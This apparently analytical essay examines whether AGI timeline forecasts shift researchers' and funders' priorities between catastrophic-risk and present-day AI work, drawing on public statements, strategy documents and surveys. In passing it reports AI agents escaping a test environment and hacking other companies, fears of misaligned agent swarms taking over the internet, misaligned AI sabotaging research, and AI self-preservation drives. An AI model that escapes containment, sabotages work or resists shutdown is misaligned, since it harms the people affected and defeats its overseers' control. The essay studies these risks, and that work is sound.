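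However, a programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still do less good than the alternatives. Shulman and Thornley compare their programme with other government spending that saves lives, such as transport regulation, but not with reducing bias in courts or protecting privacy. On their most cautious figures, it returns about $1.60 for each dollar, which a good project on present-day harms could easily exceed. A government can fund both, but a researcher with only one year has to choose, so the date still matters to her. It may matter even more if she counts only people alive today, because fewer of them will be left to benefit the longer AGI takes.

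Concern for living people can also favour speed over caution. Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count, and compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His conclusion concerns how fast to build AI, not how much to spend on making it safe, so someone could accept it and also support Shulman and Thornley's programme. She would then be helping to bring AGI forward, and her other priorities depend on when it arrives.

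## When have forecasts changed what researchers and funders work on?

In theory, expecting advanced AI sooner can make work on catastrophic risks more valuable than auditing a court's software. Since 2015, several prominent researchers, funders and company heads have said publicly when they expected advanced AI and what they had decided to do about it, so it is possible to check whether forecasts change what people do in practice.

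### Distance as a reason to wait

Andrew Ng made his remark about Mars in early 2015, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more that machines would push people out of jobs faster than industrialisation had pushed them off farms.

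But Ng also had a reason that does not depend on timelines. He saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. Someone who holds that view could come to expect human-level AI in ten years and still not fear it.

His position also hardened. In 2015 he was explaining how he spent his own time. In March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he did not mind other people setting up committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. A year later, he was saying that hype about evil AI served to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). He was now claiming that other people's concern did harm. The argument that the risk is distant cannot support that claim without the further premise that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another.

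Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a one-question survey to make a similar argument. In March 2016 an American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when they thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019). Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away beyond the foreseeable horizon. In a September article for *MIT Technology Review*, he presented the results as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

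In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine that Bostrom had never based his case on superintelligence being close. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Bostrom had written that the median dates in his own survey left too little probability on late arrival. Russell and Bostrom both expected a long wait but thought the risk was worth working on immediately, which makes them early counterexamples to the idea that people work on catastrophe because they think it is near. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

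Etzioni was right that few senior researchers expected superintelligence within 25 years, and Bostrom's survey had similar results. But Etzioni was wrong to infer that they saw no threat, because they had told him only when they expected superintelligence, not what they thought it would do. Their answers also don't show that early work would be useless, since "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or the year 3000.

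Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's inference, but they needed a further argument for starting work in 2016. They argued that by his logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. But cutting emissions now plainly helps, because today's emissions will cause later warming. The argument for early work on AI risk has to show that work done decades ahead will still be relevant. Ng denied that it would be, and Ord doubted it for most technical research.

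Their other analogy supports early work better. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If leading experts can be that wrong, forecasts should give early arrival some probability whatever the survey median, and today's work tends to matter most if superintelligence arrives early. Bostrom's argument does not need superintelligence to be imminent, but the argument for starting immediately is stronger if it might be.

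Despite the tone of their exchange, Etzioni and his critics agreed that AI could eventually be dangerous. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years or more. He and his critics disagreed about whether such a distant danger called for immediate work.

### Open Philanthropy's 10% chance

In the same year, the American funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, explained the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that it was at least 1%. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. His "bet" was mostly of senior staff time, because he was not sure he would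 find large projects to fund that year.

The 20-year window mattered to Karnofsky partly because funders can take decades to build up a field, so for them something that might happen within 20 years is urgent. He also thought the window weakened an argument he had previously given a lot of weight, that AI methods would change too much for today's technical research to stay relevant. But he also dropped that argument because conversations with researchers had persuaded him there was plenty of useful work to do however long transformative AI took.

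Karnofsky also said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. By his own account, the stakes were enough to make AI risk a focus area, and the timeline affected how much effort it received. Few people who change course say this much about the alternative, and Karnofsky said it when he made the decision.

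Karnofsky's timeline had much less to do with another of his choices. He was tentatively less inclined to work on job losses and inequality from automation, which Ng considered a more serious problem than evil AI. Karnofsky expected this problem to develop gradually, giving people time to respond, and thought it less extreme and somewhat less neglected than misuse or accidents. He also believed that the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did a lot of good. That same year, Angwin and her colleagues reported racial bias in the scores that courts used. Someone who gave more weight to that kind of harm could have accepted Karnofsky's 10% estimate and still funded something else.

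Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy later in 2016, describes how he came to take AI risk seriously. He had known the arguments since 2007 but doubted them, mainly because so few AI experts endorsed them. He assumed the experts had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question and had no particular reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and a conference on the subject followed in early 2015, but the objections he had expected did not appear. Karnofsky called this the most important factor in his change of view.

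Over the rest of 2015 he also changed his mind significantly about how soon to expect transformative AI, and he listed this among the developments that made the cause more appealing. It is hard to tell how much his estimate changed. In August 2015 GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, said only that AI able to do most or all cognitive tasks might plausibly arrive "some time this century" (*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*). That view is compatible with a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

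Karnofsky's priorities had begun to shift before he revised his timelines, which suggests that the revision was a secondary cause. He wrote in June 2014 that he hoped to make AI risk a priority if the lack of activity on it turned out to be unjustified, and that he guessed it was unjustified.

### Hinton and Bengio after GPT-4

The best-known changes of mind came in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. A few days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

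People who change their minds may misremember their earlier views, but Hinton's is on record. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he expected advanced AI no sooner than 2070, and he was already gloomy about how political systems would use it. He continued his research anyway. This favours the timeline explanation, because he already had at least some of his worries in 2015 but did not yet expect advanced AI soon.

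Besides changing his timeline, Hinton had come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can share at once what each has learned. That would be a reason to worry about advanced AI whenever it arrived. His age also made leaving Google an easier decision than it would have been in mid-career.

Yoshua Bengio went further and changed his research. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In July he told a United States Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might now be only years or decades off, and he gave this as a reason for urgency. He then turned his research towards AI safety, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it. His case comes closest to fitting the timeline explanation, because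 he revised his forecast and said the revision mattered before he changed his work.

Even so, GPT-4 and ChatGPT could have affected Hinton and Bengio in more than one way. These systems were evidence that human-level AI might come sooner, but they also vividly demonstrated what AI could already do and made the public and other researchers much more willing to listen to a warning. Because the new evidence about timelines and the demonstration came at the same time, Hinton's and Bengio's accounts cannot show how much each influenced them.

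### 80,000 Hours after its dates moved later

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, decided to focus on helping the transition to AGI go well. Its first reason, given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), was that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. In the version it first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the charity called AGI plausible by 2030. It added that governments and companies had yet to settle the laws and norms for AGI, so there was limited time to influence them.

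80,000 Hours expected to publish no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It also planned to do less to build the effective altruism community and to be choosier about advertising jobs unrelated to AGI. It said that its values had not changed and that it was responding to a changing world. But AI had been at the top of its list of problems since 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI later. As at Open Philanthropy, the shorter timeline therefore raised the share of effort that went to a risk the charity already put first.

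80,000 Hours then lengthened its timeline. Early in 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with a probability of less than half for each period. The charity kept its strategy of working on catastrophe, which makes this a counterexample, but the change in its timeline was small. At the yearly rates in the court audit example, waiting another five years roughly halves the value of a project on catastrophe, so a project that had been several times better than the alternatives would still be better.

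A reader of the original announcement, untanglerfish, had asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity had said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Some of that caution is sensible, because an organisation that reverses its plans with every new forecast will waste its staff's time. However, if organisations change course more readily when forecast dates move closer than when they move further away, more people will end up working on catastrophic risks than current forecasts alone would justify.

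### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the United States government to help build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if that ever became necessary (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The signatories gave no date for when that might be. OpenAI supported them with a message that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

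Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, inferred that the signatories think AI companies are close to fully automating their own research. The inference is natural, since few people would ask a government to prepare for something they expected in fifty years, but the statement is weak evidence about anyone's timeline. An employee who gives full automation a 10% chance in the next five years could sign it, and so could one who is sure it will happen by 2028. The statement is even weaker evidence about whether anyone's timeline had changed.

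Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pointed to a security breach that the company had disclosed a week before the statement, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, but he attached no date to this.

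According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. In June he wrote that one or two more years of the same trend would probably produce "powerful AI", a term he uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* to mean, among other things, AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. Both forecasts point to roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had held a very short timeline for at least eight months before he reached that conclusion, so the timeline alone cannot have been enough to produce it.

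Amodei gave two reasons for changing his position. One was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The other was the incident at OpenAI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Faster progress may well have shortened his timeline too, but he framed the problem as a race between capabilities and the measures to control them, and did not give a revised date for powerful AI.

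Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when Bengio and others called for a pause, because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought models had become informative enough that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Ng had declined to work on dangerous AI because he could not see how to do it productively. For both of them, timing matters largely because it affects whether useful work is possible yet, but Amodei reached the opposite conclusion because he thought researchers now had the right systems to study.

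Other things had changed as well by September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that an Anthropic employee's resignation had brought safety concerns into the mainstream, and that two American companies were so far ahead that they could slow down without the United States losing its lead. It also mentions readers who took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei's essay alone cannot rule that out. Actions that disadvantage the company are better evidence, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that at the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is short, and he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

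### Who announces a change of mind

These people's accounts are good evidence of the reasons they had, but weak evidence of what would have happened without those reasons. Karnofsky came closest to addressing that with his remark about a negligible chance of early arrival. A better test would be to ask funders and researchers now what they would work on if they learned that AGI was twice as far away, then compare their answers with what they do when their forecasts change.

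The selection of cases is a bigger problem than memory. A researcher who switches fields because of a new forecast has something to announce, and if he is as famous as Hinton, newspapers will report it. A researcher who comes to expect AGI within ten years but keeps studying algorithmic bias has no reason to publish anything, and neither does someone in AI safety who decides that AGI is forty years off but stays in the job. Both cases would count against the timeline explanation, and both could be common without leaving any public trace. So we can learn almost nothing from the number of well-known conversions about how often researchers change priorities when their timelines change.

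The people whose work changed also came from a narrow range of backgrounds. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers making AI more capable, Amodei was running a company that builds it, and Karnofsky and the staff of 80,000 Hours already belonged to organisations that compare causes to find where they can do the most good. None of them had made a career of studying discrimination, privacy or labour exploitation. Their accounts are evidence that forecasts can lead people to work on catastrophic risks, or to do more of that work, but none describes someone who moved from AI ethics to AI safety because of a forecast.

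## How do timelines divide researchers who all work on catastrophic risk?

People in AI safety agree that catastrophic risk from advanced AI is worth working on, but they disagree about which work to do. Comparing them with one another helps test whether timelines shape priorities, because it leaves out most of the differences in values that separate AI safety from AI ethics. If timelines do, people who expect AGI in three years should choose different work from people who expect it in thirty, even when both fear the same outcome.

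### Planning for AGI within about five years

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published *What’s the short timeline plan?*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of capability. Sam Bowman and Holden Karnofsky had each listed steps for a scenario like this, but Hobbhahn thought the lists were inadequate given the stakes. He thought AI was becoming so capable that it was irresponsible to act without a clear plan. He described the post as a low-effort personal opinion and said he mostly wanted to hear other people's views.

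A plan that has to work by 2027 leaves no time to train a doctoral student or found a research field, so it has to rely on people and institutions already in place. People who plan for short timelines can still disagree about how much to expect from technical tools and how much from governments. In the discussion of *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader said that Hobbhahn's plan assumed governments would stay out of the way and relied almost entirely on technical tools. The reader sketched an alternative for the same short timelines, in which the United States government oversees AGI development much more closely, restrains the race between companies and brings about major improvements in security.

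Google DeepMind offers the clearest case of a timeline narrowing a research programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the company plans to prevent severe harm from AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues are highly uncertain when AGI will arrive but find 2030 plausible, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards the company could quickly add to the kind of AI it already builds. They leave out foundational research that might take many years, although they think it could make AI safer in the long run.

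Shah and colleagues review AGI forecasts that range over many decades and conclude that nobody should be confident in any of them. They don't predict AGI by 2030, but the possibility of early arrival shaped their plan, as it did Karnofsky's in 2016, when he put the chance at 10%. This approach is compatible with co-author Allan Dafoe's 2016 reply to Etzioni, because a risk can matter no matter when AGI arrives, and the date can still determine which research comes first.

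Timelines explain only part of what DeepMind leaves out, because it sets aside two kinds of risk for reasons that would apply equally well if AGI were thirty years away. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (AI knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and which no single one of them could have prevented. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones very unlikely, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can hardly supply.

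Their approach also depends on companies continuing to build AI in roughly the present way. Shah and colleagues judged this likely over a five-year horizon, which they chose partly because it is hard to plan further ahead in such a fast-moving field. If progress stalls, they expect the approach to fail gracefully, since there will be less danger to guard against. But if a different kind of AI replaces today's, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. A short-timeline programme is therefore weakest if AGI arrives late because it needs methods that nobody has invented yet.

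### Work that pays off in ten or twenty years

Toby Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought lists work that can do a great deal of good, but only after several years, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD, training students in AI safety or governance, rising through the ranks of a government, and doing the foundational research that DeepMind left out. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, thinks people working on AI risk are probably undervaluing work that takes five years or more to produce benefits. He gives the example of AI governance, a field Dafoe was trying to found when they met ten years earlier. Ord didn't know then what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

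Ord's examples, which include his own book on existential risk and the charity he co-founded, are all successes. They leave out fields that nobody joined and books that nobody read, so they show that slow work can have very large benefits but not how often it does. His general point is easier to defend, because if AGI arrives in three years, there is no time for the growth in money, people and understanding that Forethought counts in favour of longer timelines.

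A later date also changes which governance work makes sense. Ord expects that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the United States will have the same president and the field will have the same major companies. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a much stronger Chinese chip industry, double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about AI. He therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to consider policies that couldn't succeed today, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please the people who run companies and governments now. Access to those people is much more valuable to someone who expects AGI in 2028.

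Ord argues against planning for a single date. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known proponents of short timelines, has a very wide distribution. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that, with 24% left for later dates. This puts the chance that such AI arrives after January 2033 at 37%. Even under this forecast, the field has reason to fund some slow work, even if Kokotajlo himself does better to work on fast projects.

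One reader of the Forethought essay accepted most of this but still thought most people in the field should focus on short timelines. This reader put the chance of AI research being fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader also thought that work aimed at early AGI would still be fairly useful if AGI came late, while work aimed at late AGI tended to be less useful if AGI came early.

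If AGI is late because companies improve the same kind of AI more slowly than expected, safeguards designed for today's systems should stay useful. If it is late because it needs a new kind of AI, Shah and colleagues expect many of their plans to become obsolete. Recruitment is also hard to postpone without harm, because a field that starts growing in 2030 will be smaller in 2040 than one that started in 2026.

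In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Nesov argued that slow research can keep its value even if AGI comes early, because future AI could continue an unfinished research programme. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. So it could be reasonable to start research that humans alone would need decades to finish. This is a good reply to DeepMind's reason for leaving out foundational research, but it assumes that people can trust AI to continue the work. Shah and colleagues warn that it would be hard to stop a misaligned system from sabotaging novel research, because people may be unable to check the results.

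### If AGI is several decades away

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all the work people now do remotely, and a 30% chance of this within ten years. He was then at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. He called his views aggressive compared with most people's, but most people in AI had much shorter timelines.

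His main argument uses revenue as a measure of AI's usefulness. He estimated that remote work earns its workers about $20 trillion a year worldwide and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, would reach that level. If it kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would take seven or eight years. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and has grown far more slowly since. A moderate slowdown would delay the date by decades.

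Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development through software improvements alone, since researchers need computing power and data for experiments as well as ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. Kokotajlo and others who expect AGI soon usually rely on this kind of acceleration. Erdil called his own arguments against it "not very strong".

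Nvidia's revenue is a crude guide to when AI will replace workers, and Erdil's conclusion depends heavily on a slowdown he inferred from a few years of data and one historical comparison. Ord notes that since 2023 Erdil's dates have moved earlier and Kokotajlo's have moved later. The dates also depend on which milestone is being forecast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives roughly 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median for when the United States economy will grow by more than 5% a year.

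Erdil's essay makes no recommendations about safety, but it suggests that technical work on today's systems could stay more relevant than it would in most long-timeline scenarios. He gets his late date from limits on money, computing power and data, and his argument doesn't require a new kind of AI. He also expects AI to automate much of the economy before it transforms economic growth. If so, people would live alongside very useful AI for years before progress became explosive, and they would have to cope with the effects of automation itself.

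The table compares the work that each expectation favours. Several of the entries for later dates come from Ord, perhaps because few people who expect AGI to take several decades publish plans for making it safe.

| Expected arrival | Technical research | Governance | Training researchers | Threat to work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 5 years | Shah and colleagues: safeguards that companies can add quickly to current systems | Hobbhahn's reader: government oversight of AGI development and better security | Forethought: rely on experienced people who can start at once | Hobbhahn: AI that can replace top researchers inside AI companies |
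| In 10 to 20 years | Ord: foundational research | Ord: long careers in government, and policies that could not succeed today | Ord: PhDs and the training of students | Forethought: a bad future even without an AI takeover |
| In several decades | Ord in 2014: leave most specialist work until later | Karnofsky in 2016: build up the field, which can take funders decades | Ord in 2014: recruit people who will recruit others | Implied by Erdil: the effects of an economy that AI has largely automated |

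### Does a longer timeline favour slower threats?

Of the differences between researchers, the choice of threat is the hardest to link to timelines, because a threat can unfold slowly and still be near. The leading example is gradual disempowerment. Most writing on AI catastrophe has concentrated on people misusing AI or on AI systems suddenly seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people lose control little by little, even if no AI system plots against them.

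Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and they spend their wages on what they want. Governments depend on taxes from citizens and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so comes from being needed.

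If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on employing people will lose to those that don't. Workers lose their wages and, with them, their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to lobby for laws that allow further automation, and if the state supports people without jobs, they come to rely on it even though it no longer needs them. Eventually, people might be unable to get enough resources to survive.

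Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, because each system could be following its instructions perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, but they propose other work, such as tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, limiting what AI may decide without human oversight, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They also call for fundamental research, drawing on economics, political science and sociology, on how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep serving people.

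There are good reasons to give this threat more weight if AGI is far off. AI can start replacing workers and officials long before it is capable enough to seize control. If the most capable systems arrive in 2028, people will still mostly run society, but by 2045 they may already have handed over many jobs and decisions to AI. The extra years also give technical researchers more time to learn how to control individual systems, which would remove some of the risk of sudden takeover but little of this one. New institutions and fields of research also take a long time to build. One reader of Ord's essay complained that almost none of the research they had seen on problems other than alignment explained how to solve them if timelines were short. The best answer this reader had found was to pause AI development.

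People who worry about gradual disempowerment don't necessarily expect AGI late. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen without a single transformative advance, so their case does not depend on a particular date for AGI. They quote Andrew Critch, who put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AGI and dying out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. The commentator Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise warns that "gradual" means slower than the standard scenario but may still mean only a few years. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of these scenarios, points to uninterrupted technological progress in AI as one of their common assumptions.

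When AGI arrives and how quickly people then lose control are separate questions. Critch, for example, expects AGI early but a gradual loss of control. Late dates and slow transitions often go together, perhaps partly because doubts about software improving itself, such as Erdil's, support both. A researcher who moved their AGI forecast from 2030 to 2045 without changing their mind about speed would have less reason to switch to work on gradual disempowerment than one who had come to share Erdil's doubts.

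The work may also be urgent even if the date is late. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would weaken people's ability to correct mistakes through means such as elections and protest. If so, people would have to act before they lose that ability, which could happen well before the worst harm and even before AGI.

### What AI safety leaders said in February 2026

These are the views of people who chose to publish them. A more systematic source is a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organisers collected answers in February 2026, and 59 respondents agreed to let them publish the results.

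The survey defined AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them. The definition included physical work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk jobs alone.

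| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The risk question combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, but not all respondents regarded these as equally bad. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. Respondents who gave a high probability were therefore not always predicting catastrophe.

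People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so we can't rule out that the two were unrelated.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various threats, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power or make an authoritarian state permanent, had the highest average rating at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the future beyond avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the threat most closely associated with AI safety, averaged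 −0.14.

The answers behind this last average differed by timeline. Respondents whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The timeline explanation predicts this kind of pattern, since an earlier AGI leaves less time to learn how to control it. But the organisers reported such a split only for misaligned AI, so the survey does not show whether people with later dates wanted to move those resources to slower threats.

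It is also unclear what respondents meant by "fewer". The question was about changes from current spending, and some respondents said they had favoured whatever seemed most neglected. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still want any extra money to go elsewhere. A critic of the survey suspected that some people had voted for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause meant less for another.

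Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%. Nearly three-quarters of the group gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035, so short timelines don't necessarily lead people to prioritise technical work. In their memos for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was holding the field back more than a shortage of money. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations than to recruit beginners, which makes sense in a field where people expect AGI within ten years.

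The survey's main weakness is its sample. The organisers acknowledged that respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. The critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, which he guessed made up perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. He also said the organisers had given attendees memos that argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent.

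Selection also affects the dates respondents gave. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career in AI safety, and people who worry about present-day harms and doubt that AGI is close are more likely to work in AI ethics. Neither group is likely to be invited to a summit on existential security. The latest date anyone gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2045, so the group with "longer" timelines expected AGI in 7 to 19 years. The survey doesn't cover people who expect AGI in several decades, who are the most likely to have quite different priorities.

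This kind of selection could also hide a link between when people expect AGI and how much they fear it. People who expect AGI in 2045 may join the field only if they think the risk is unusually high, while people who expect it in 2029 may join even if they think the risk is moderate. Those in the sample who expect AGI late would then be more worried than most people who expect it late, which would push the correlation towards zero. Among people with a wider range of timelines and careers, the correlation could be stronger than −0.25.

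## Do researchers who expect AGI sooner worry more about catastrophe?

Among the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see slightly more risk, but all of them had already chosen to work on catastrophic risk. A better test needs a sample that includes people who have never worked on it. Three surveys of AI researchers come close. One asked whether AGI is too far away to worry about, another asked what worries researchers most, and the third asked for both AI timelines and the probability of extinction. None of them sampled AI ethics researchers as a separate group, so they can be used to compare safety researchers with other people in AI, but not with AI ethics researchers specifically.

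### Is AGI too far away to worry about?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides the most direct measure. Field emailed 1,090 people who had a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

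Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with. The table gives each group's average rating of each statement, and the last column shows how ratings of that statement correlate with ratings of the "too far away" statement.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Correlation with "too far away" |
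|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | – |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 0.33 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.30 |
| People can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 0.23 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | −0.01 |
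| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | −0.24 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | −0.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | −0.31 |

Safety researchers disagreed that AGI is too far away, while academics were close to neutral. The timeline explanation predicts such a gap in its first test, and the difference was 1.3 points, or about one standard deviation. But the two groups were even further apart on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (1.2 standard deviations) and on whether the risks are overstated (1.4). Safety researchers think AGI is closer than academics do, but they also expect it to be much harder to control.

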